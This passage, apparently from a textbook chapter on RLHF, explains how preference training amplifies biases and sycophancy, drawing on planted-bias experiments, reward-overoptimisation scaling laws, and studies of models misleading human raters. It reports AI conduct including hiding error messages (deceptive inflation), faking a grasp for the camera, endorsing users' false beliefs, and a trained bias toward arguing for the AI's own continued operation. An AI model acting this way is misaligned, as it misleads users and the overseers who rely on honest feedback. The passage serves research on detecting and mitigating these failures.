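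On a mixed set of test prompts, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO, and from 0.20 to 0.60 under best-of-16. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers to be better, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought the training was a success.

Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-16 selection with nine less trivial biases, and all nine became more common. The biases included promoting Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, claiming that one sex is superior, and arguing for the AI's own continued operation.

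### Which part of the setup caused it

To check whether GPT-4.1's choices were unusual, the researchers recruited 20 people, who each picked the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts. Their choices produced nearly the same skew. The researchers also used two more policies to test the link between bias and quality. The biased answers were only slightly better than the others in one policy and about equally good in the other.

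| Quality of the biased answers | Annotator | Only chosen answer biased | Only rejected answer biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | GPT-4.1 | 41.21% | 0.12% |
| Much better | People | 36.05% | 1.31% |
| Slightly better | GPT-4.1 | 22.56% | 0.66% |
| About equal | GPT-4.1 | 5.74% | 9.21% |

Best-of-16 raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2% when the biased answers were slightly better, but did not raise it when quality was about equal. The increase therefore required a link between bias and quality, but the link did not have to be strong, because a comparison doesn't record how much better the winning answer was.

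The trigger phrase made little difference. A policy trained to link "AI" with quality on all prompts went from 45.4% to 97.2% under best-of-16.

One control used four reward models from other developers, which had never been trained on this policy's answers. They passed the matched-pair test, preferring the version with "AI" in only 13 to 30% of pairs. Yet when they selected among the policy's answers, the bias rate still rose. Most of the policy's good answers contained the word, so any scorer that recognised quality would pick answers containing it. Auditing the reward model alone would have found nothing wrong here, so developers also have to count how often features appear in the policy's high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

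The opposite control kept the biased reward model and replaced the policy. Hahm and colleagues used PPO to train two models that had no link between "AI" and quality. At the checkpoint with the best answers, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A biased reward model can therefore spread the bias to a new policy, but the increases were far smaller than the original policy's rise to 100%. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the original policy's own habit caused most of its rise.

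When the researchers mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough to produce about as much amplification as the original dataset.

### Detecting it and trying to stop it

The detection method relies on the policy giving two distinct kinds of answer. For each prompt, the researchers drew 512 answers and recorded the network's internal representation of each. They looked for the direction that best separated high-reward answers from low-reward ones, and tested whether the answers formed two clusters along it. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method also revealed the trigger.

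The test is much less reliable for individual prompts. Only 44% of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger, and it missed 44% of all the prompts that did. Answers can form clumps for reasons other than bias, such as differences in quality among answers without the word. The method might be useful for screening whole models, but it would probably be poor at finding a bias that varied smoothly with quality and left no clumps.

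Hahm and colleagues then tried two kinds of mitigation. The first was to repeat RLHF, each time adding comparisons between answers from the best policy so far and retraining the reward model. By then almost all of those answers contained "AI", so the word seldom distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one. The share of pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased fell from 41.21% to 16.88% over five rounds. The bias grew much more slowly in the fifth round, but so did quality.

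The second was to use reward models designed to resist reward hacking. The table shows how the policy did under PPO with each. The win rate is how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's.

| Reward model | Highest bias rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | Above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

None of the mitigations produced good answers without the bias. But the experiment made this hard to achieve, because a reward model can only select from what the policy writes, and the researchers had taught the policy that answers without the word "AI" should be bad. The same mitigations might work better on a policy that could already write good answers both with and without the word.

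### Could the same thing happen by accident?

The researchers planted the correlation, and they say that whether alignment tampering would emerge in normal training remains an open question. Their main setup was extreme, with one group of answers written to be harmful. The experiment with slightly better answers is more relevant to ordinary development, since many features of style, apparently including length and lists, must have a small correlation with quality in any policy's output. The amplification therefore needs no special explanation. The experiment doesn't show how often a *harmful* trait, such as a political slant, comes to accompany good answers without anyone arranging it. Hahm and colleagues cite one hint, a finding that reward models trained on data about truthfulness can show political bias.

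OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that accidentally favored a harmless trait. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of this increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, a reward meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task.

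The habit then spread to training samples that did not use the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. Developers also reused the models' outputs as examples for supervised training, and the investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop, in which a rewarded tic appears more often in the outputs and then in the next set of training examples.

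This resembles what Hahm and colleagues built deliberately. A meaningless feature accompanied a quality that developers wanted, the reward favoured it, and the model's own outputs carried it into later training data. The audit does not show why the reward favoured the feature. The outputs were not matched pairs, so those with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful. OpenAI also reports how many datasets had a higher average score for outputs with creature words, but not how much higher.

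The tic was easy to notice because goblins are funny and users complained. A slight preference for one brand or one side in politics would be harder to spot.

### Matching or manipulation?

Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering because alignment tampering changes the reward function to reinforce an unwanted behaviour rather than to maximise reward. Whether something counts as matching or manipulation depends on where the score came from, and the answer differs for the annotators and the reward model.

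The policy was matching with respect to the annotators, because its answers did not change the beliefs or preferences of GPT-4.1 or the human judges. They picked the better answers, and people who had never encountered this policy would presumably have picked the same ones.

Training on this policy's answers changed the reward model, which rewarded the word "AI" where reward models trained on other data penalized it. The policy didn't plan this, but manipulation as defined here doesn't require a plan. The designers relied on the comparisons to show what people want, and the policy's answers made the comparisons misleading for one feature. By Everitt and colleagues' standard, this is a form of feedback tampering.

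But the change contributed little to the score. During best-of-N selection, the reward model gave the policy's biased answers an average of 6.57 and its unbiased ones −1.91, a gap of about 8.5 points. In the matched pairs, where only the word differed, the gap was 0.6 points. The two sets of answers came from different models, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that more than nine-tenths of the advantage came from quality and would have remained with a frozen source. The result with the outside reward models is consistent with this estimate. The case is therefore mostly matching, with a little manipulation.

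The distinction affects what developers should change. The annotators needed different answers to compare, including good ones that never mentioned AI. More careful annotators would not have helped, because the original ones made no mistake.

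## Calculating which behaviours optimisation will amplify

An audit can show that a reward model gives agreement higher scores, but not how much more often a policy will agree after training. The increase also depends on how often the starting policy agrees and how hard the developers optimise. For an idealised version of RLHF, the change can be calculated exactly.

### The objective and its solution

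The penalty that keeps an RLHF policy near its starting point is usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ on a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as $\pi$ favours answers that $\pi_{\text{base}}$ seldom wrote. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The *KL-regularised objective* subtracts this penalty from the average reward:

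$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

This notation comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and so more optimisation pressure. Many other papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ in those papers means less optimisation pressure.

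If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the best one is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

To see why, we can solve this formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*_\beta$.

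Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\beta = 2$, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so in this idealised setting optimisation can only amplify what the starting policy already does.

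### When a behaviour grows

Let $g(x,y)$ measure some behaviour, for example by being 1 when an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting its average under the old policy gives the main result of Shapira and colleagues:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

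Since $Z$ is positive, a behaviour grows exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting policy's answers, meaning that the two tend to be high together. The word "AI", which Hahm and colleagues planted, spread because the policy's high-scoring answers contained it.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result is simplest in terms of odds. If $p$ is the starting rate and $p'$ the new one, then

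$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with the behaviour and $m_0$ is its average over answers without it.

Suppose the assistant from the first section endorses the user's false belief about antibiotics 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then prefer agreement about 62% of the time, a fairly mild bias. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5\beta}$, so at $\beta = 2$ the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68 and the rate from 20% to 40%.

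| Starting rate | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

The second row shows how much the starting policy matters. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting policy is confident enough of the facts to give the same answer whatever the user thinks. This holds at moderate optimisation pressure, but at $\beta = 10$ even an answer that the starting policy gives 1% of the time becomes the usual one.

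The KL penalty gives less protection here than one might expect. Raising the rate at which a policy endorses false beliefs from 20% to 40% adds only 0.11 nats of KL divergence, so the policy can make this change and still stay close to its starting point overall.

### Average reward can point the wrong way

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change in behaviour is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$. Developers then only need to compare average rewards. If answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user, optimisation will make agreement more common.

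Under stronger pressure, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting answer earns 1 point, while 99% of agreeing answers earn nothing and the other 1% earn 3 points, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreement averages only 0.03 points, and at $\beta = 1$ training reduces it from 20% to 10%. At $\beta = 3$, however, it rises to 51%, because the rare 3-point answers are weighted by $e^9$, which is large enough to outweigh their rarity. A developer who checked the average gap and saw sycophancy fall under weak pressure could therefore wrongly expect it to fall under stronger pressure too. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in the other direction, where rare, high-scoring corrections eventually outweigh agreement.

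### Choosing the best of N answers

*Best-of-N* selection returns whichever of the policy's $N$ answers to a prompt has the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and it could have been any of the $N$ draws. Selection therefore multiplies its starting probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, if we ignore ties. The change in behaviour is

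$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Only the ranking of the rewards matters in best-of-n sampling. If 20% of answers agree with the user and every one of them scores higher than every answer that corrects the user, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 59% of the time, whether the lead is half a point or a hundredth of a point. If the agreeing answer scores higher in only 75% of pairs containing one of each kind, best-of-2 raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 28%.

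The multiplier can never exceed $N$, which limits how common a rare behaviour can become. Best-of-16 can raise a behaviour's frequency from 1% to at most 15%, however highly the reward model scores it.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The calculations so far take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues also ask which patterns in the comparisons make a reward model favour agreement. Only *mixed pairs* are directly informative, because they set an agreeing answer $y_1$ against a correcting answer $y_0$. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* averages the score difference that would explain raters' choices on these pairs. For the Bradley–Terry model, this is the average log-odds that agreement wins:

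$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If raters prefer agreement 62% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ is 0.5, the reward gap in the example.

Counting wins would be simpler but can give the wrong sign. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall. But $B$ is −0.09, so the reward model will on average score agreement lower.

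$B$ equals the average reward gap when developers have unlimited comparisons, the reward model can fit any set of scores, and raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The last condition fails if, for instance, raters judge different pairs by different standards. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case with four answers, where $B$ is about 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

They also prove a weaker guarantee for when the formula does not hold. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The gap is then at least

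$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $B = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a gap of at least 0.28 is still guaranteed when the average error is 2 percentage points, but no gap is guaranteed when it is 5 points. Because the statistic concerns average rewards, it predicts changes in behaviour only when optimisation pressure is weak.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias towards agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and it would be fairly easy to test by having the prompt's author and strangers rate the same answers.

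### Evidence from trained assistants

Researchers suspected that preference training encourages sycophancy before this theory existed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem even though they could name the right poet. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

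To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then predicted from those features which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, although raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Even a small bias in the data is enough to matter, because a 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at $\beta = 2$ would take the assistant in the worked example from 20% to 29%.

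They then optimised against the reward model behind Claude 2. Biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes both increased during reinforcement learning, but best-of-N selection from a different starting policy made the model repeat the user's mistakes less often. The covariance result is consistent with this difference, because the sign of the covariance depends on the starting policy and the prompts as well as the reward.

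The reward model was unreliable on difficult cases. Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive endorsements of 266 common misconceptions with true answers. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. When the reward model selected the best of 4,096 answers from a policy told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the hardest misconceptions were still endorsed. A perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often did not select a true answer when one was available.

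Shapira and colleagues measured this tilt using questions from the earlier study. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Three reward models, from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

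They next divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from another policy. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The covariance formula did not guarantee this result, because the tilt was a difference in average reward, whereas best-of-N depends on ranks, and because the new policy wrote its answers without instructions to agree or correct. The test therefore gives some reason to trust predictions from average rewards, which take little compute to measure. The policy also became more sycophantic after PPO training.

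The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The agreeing answers came from a model told to support the user and the correcting ones from a model told to put accuracy first, so they may also differ in warmth, confidence or length. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for it. Their prompts also include a version in which the user tentatively suggests the *correct* answer, and in that case favouring agreement would not be a fault. Pairs of answers that differ only in whether they endorse a false belief would give a better estimate.

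### Habits that start before preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and the theory doesn't explain how it got there. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tracked it across 13 versions of open models from five families. Some were *base models*, trained only to continue text, and others had also undergone supervised training on demonstrations, preference optimisation, or both.

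The measurements separate how firmly a model favours its own answer from how much a user's suggestion shifts it. Firmness is the lead, in log-odds, of the model's own answer over the suggested one. The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces that lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model may therefore look resistant to users just because its initial lead was large, and the same firmness would make its wrong answers harder to correct.

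All the base models already deferred to claims placed in the prompt, and they gave some speakers more weight than others, for example trusting a professor over a stranger known to be unreliable. Yao and colleagues compared base models with the released models built from them on ten such rankings across four datasets, and the direction of the ranking matched in 196 of 200 cases. Preference training can't be the origin of this deference, though it may strengthen it.

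The tendency to give in during a conversation developed differently. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every version from the supervised stage onward gave them up more often. Preference optimisation then reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at each stage. When the user named an alternative, later versions switched to it 61 to 100% of the time, and most switched almost as readily on answers they had held firmly.

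This is compatible with the amplification theory, but the theory explains less of sycophancy than the title *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* might suggest. It describes how preference optimisation strengthens or weakens a behaviour the policy already has, depending on whether the reward favours it. Yao and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may differ in larger models that reason before they answer.

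The disagreement is also partly about what to count as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and notes that current research does not evaluate whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### A penalty on agreement

If a reward gap causes the amplification, developers can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that endorses false beliefs no more often than the starting policy and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF result. There is exactly one. Developers can reach it by running RLHF with a reward that deducts

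$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from every answer that endorses the user's false belief. In the worked example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure and the rate returns to 20%. It doesn't fall below 20%, because the penalty only cancels what optimisation would have added.

The right penalty usually depends on the optimisation pressure. For the rare, charming answers described earlier, it is zero at $\beta = 1$ and 0.47 at $\beta = 3$. A separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps the average rate from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts.

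The penalty requires a detector that identifies both when the user is wrong and when an answer endorses the error. A detector that only identified agreement would also penalise the assistant for confirming that antibiotics work against a bacterial infection. Since the policy would train against the detector, it could learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out the facts that contradict them.

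Shapira and colleagues derived this correction but did not test it in a full training run. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result supports the idea of penalising agreement, but it doesn't show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

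The theory behind the penalty is also idealised, because it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, the policy has limited capacity and training stops early. The analysis of raters' choices assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a reward model also makes errors that don't come from raters' biases, and strong optimisation can exploit those too.

### How much optimisation is too much

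Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy exploits errors in its reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the smaller models. This let them compare the score that a policy was maximising with the score that the gold model gave it.

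At first both scores rose. Later the learned score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is *over-optimisation*. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which grows very slowly with the number of answers, $N$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

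The covariance result helps explain why the gold score peaks. Under the idealised objective, any quantity changes with $\beta$ at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward under the *current* policy. The gold score therefore peaks when its covariance with the learned reward falls to zero. After that point, answers with higher learned rewards tend to have lower gold scores.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Under their assumptions, simple random error in the rewards would waste some of the optimisation but never make the gold score fall. The gold score declined less with larger reward models. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on training settings.

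*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they skip the reward model, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits them well. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like

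$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Allowing more than about $\log M$ gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%.

They tested the dependence on $M$ over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. The formula fitted closely under both best-of-N and a simulated version of the exponential reweighting. But for the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

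A model stands in for the human in both experiments, so these curves can't reveal faults in the human judgements themselves. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. It matters a great deal for sycophancy because, if raters like agreement, a gold score built from their choices will rise as the assistant agrees more often. In the worked example, the average reward from agreement rises from 0.10 at the start to 0.32 at $\beta = 4$. Developers looking at that score would see no reason to stop, even though the assistant now endorses the user's false belief more than three times as often.

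## Testing whether human raters are being misled

To find out whether training has made human raters worse judges, developers have to compare the raters' judgements with an independent record of the truth.

### A perfect predictor of ratings also predicts the mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that even flawless learning from human ratings would go wrong. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that predicts ratings perfectly must also predict the errors and will give high scores to the outputs that cause them. The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes his argument in full and then disputes it.

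Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers about antibiotics and 30% of wrong ones, but 95% of wrong answers that cite an invented clinical trial. The best predictor of approval would score the answers with invented trials above the correct ones. A model that tracked correctness would score them low, and so would predict ratings less well. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because raters would still approve about 95% of these answers. Random rating errors are less of a problem, since they average out.

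Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. One speaker in the dialogue accepts that ratings are biased but asks why that should be lethal, since a reward model that is slightly wrong in some places should lose only a little value there. The other replies that small errors everywhere would be tolerable, but ratings can be wildly wrong in some situations, and strong optimisation selects for those situations.

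The first speaker also considers having people rate a fixed set of descriptions, much as in offline RLHF. That would stop training from reinforcing misrepresentations that raters miss in the system's own outputs. But the speaker concedes that a policy can still exploit the reward model fitted to those ratings.

They disagree mainly about what a trained system would come to pursue. The first speaker thinks that with enough examples of happy people, it might learn roughly what happiness is and aim for that. The second speaker expects it to aim for high ratings instead, because wherever happiness and high ratings differ in training, high ratings earn the reward. The first speaker answers that a system may learn simple rules, such as not harming people, long before it has a detailed model of how raters work, and that some of those rules may last.

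Yudkowsky's claim applies only to a system that really does maximise ratings, and the second speaker points out that it doesn't establish that training produces one. *Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* makes a similar point, that whether agents trained this way learn to deceive people depends on empirical facts. That seems right. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect optimisation to exploit raters' errors, but it provides no estimate of how much damage an ordinary training run does.

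### Reporting what is true or what a person would believe

In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues posed a closely related problem, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and can detect whether it is still there, while people see only the camera footage. Developers train the system to answer questions about the diamond and grade its answers by their own judgement. The system could score equally well by reporting what it has detected or by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe.

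The two strategies give the same answers whenever the people are right, but different answers when a thief holds a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The people then think the diamond is safe, so they mark the true answer wrong and the false one right. Training on their judgements therefore never favours the honest strategy, and it favours the other one when their answers differ.

In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues described an early example in which they used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched from a single camera angle, and the hand learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

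### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. A policy brings about a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log or a video, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o(s))$ about which events $s'$ might lie behind it. She then judges by the average value of those possibilities:

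$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

With unlimited comparisons, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, ordinary RLHF recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. It therefore trains the policy to maximise how good events look. The rater's mistake about a particular sequence is either an overestimate or an underestimate:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big) \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

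Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose an attempted installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user can't fix a problem she doesn't know about. Success always shows in the log, so an empty log means either that a failure was hidden or that the assistant didn't attempt the installation, which is worth 0. If the rater thinks there is only a 20% chance of a hidden failure, she values an empty log at −1.

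In a second case, the installation always works and is worth 6 points. The assistant normally prints very little, so the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that it did nothing and values the result at 3 points. The assistant can prove its success by printing a huge log, but the clutter reduces the value to the user by 1 point.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater | Overestimate | Underestimate |
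|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, shows errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries, hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Succeeds, short log | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Succeeds, huge log | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

RLHF favours hiding errors in the first case and printing the huge log in the second, although both are worse for the user. Hiding errors is *deceptive inflation*, which means that the assistant looks better than the truly best policy would, and the rater overestimates it more. Printing the huge log is *overjustification*, which means that the rater underestimates the assistant less than they would the best policy, but the assistant gives up real value to make that better impression.

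Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is worse than the truly best one (assuming that each state always produces the same observation). The reason is short. If $J$ is a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value, and bars denote averages, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The policy that RLHF chooses looks at least as good as the best policy but has a lower true value, so the difference between apparent and true value is larger for it. This difference can be larger only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both.

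Hiding an error is signal manipulation because it changes what the source can see. The huge log also changes what the source can see, but it leaves the rater with a true belief, so the harm comes from the resources it uses, not from deception.

In this example, hiding errors is advantageous until the rater is at least 80% sure that an empty log conceals a failure. If she knew that the assistant hid every error, she would read each empty log correctly, and hiding errors would no longer help. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy gives accurate feedback on average, though they call that case unrealistic.

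If developers know what raters believe when they see each observation, they can sometimes infer the true values from the ratings. In other cases, several different sets of values fit the same ratings, and a policy trained on the wrong set can be arbitrarily bad. The model also makes RLHF look better than it is in practice, because it assumes one rater with fixed values and consistent choices and leaves out assistants that simply tell the rater things went well.

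### Comparing raters before and after training

The theory identifies which behaviours would be rewarded. To find out whether a training run has produced them, researchers can save the policy before and after RLHF and give both versions the same questions. People then judge the outputs without knowing which version they came from, and the researchers compare those judgements with the correct answers. The main measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. The questions must have known answers but be hard for raters to check in the time they have.

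Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; presented at ICLR 2025) to find out whether misleading behaviour appears when nobody sets out to produce it. Earlier experimenters had mostly told models to deceive people, or trained them on harmful examples or on rewards designed to be exploited.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

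The researchers trained small open models with PPO, using Llama-2-7B for the stories and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. They used two reward models for the stories. The task-specific one imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the general one came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

The researchers lacked enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked code. Because the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This crude reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, almost as well as the raters' judgements correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

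For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dropped some recruits after a trial phase for low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. They paid raters more for correct judgements and never showed anyone the same question twice.

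| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
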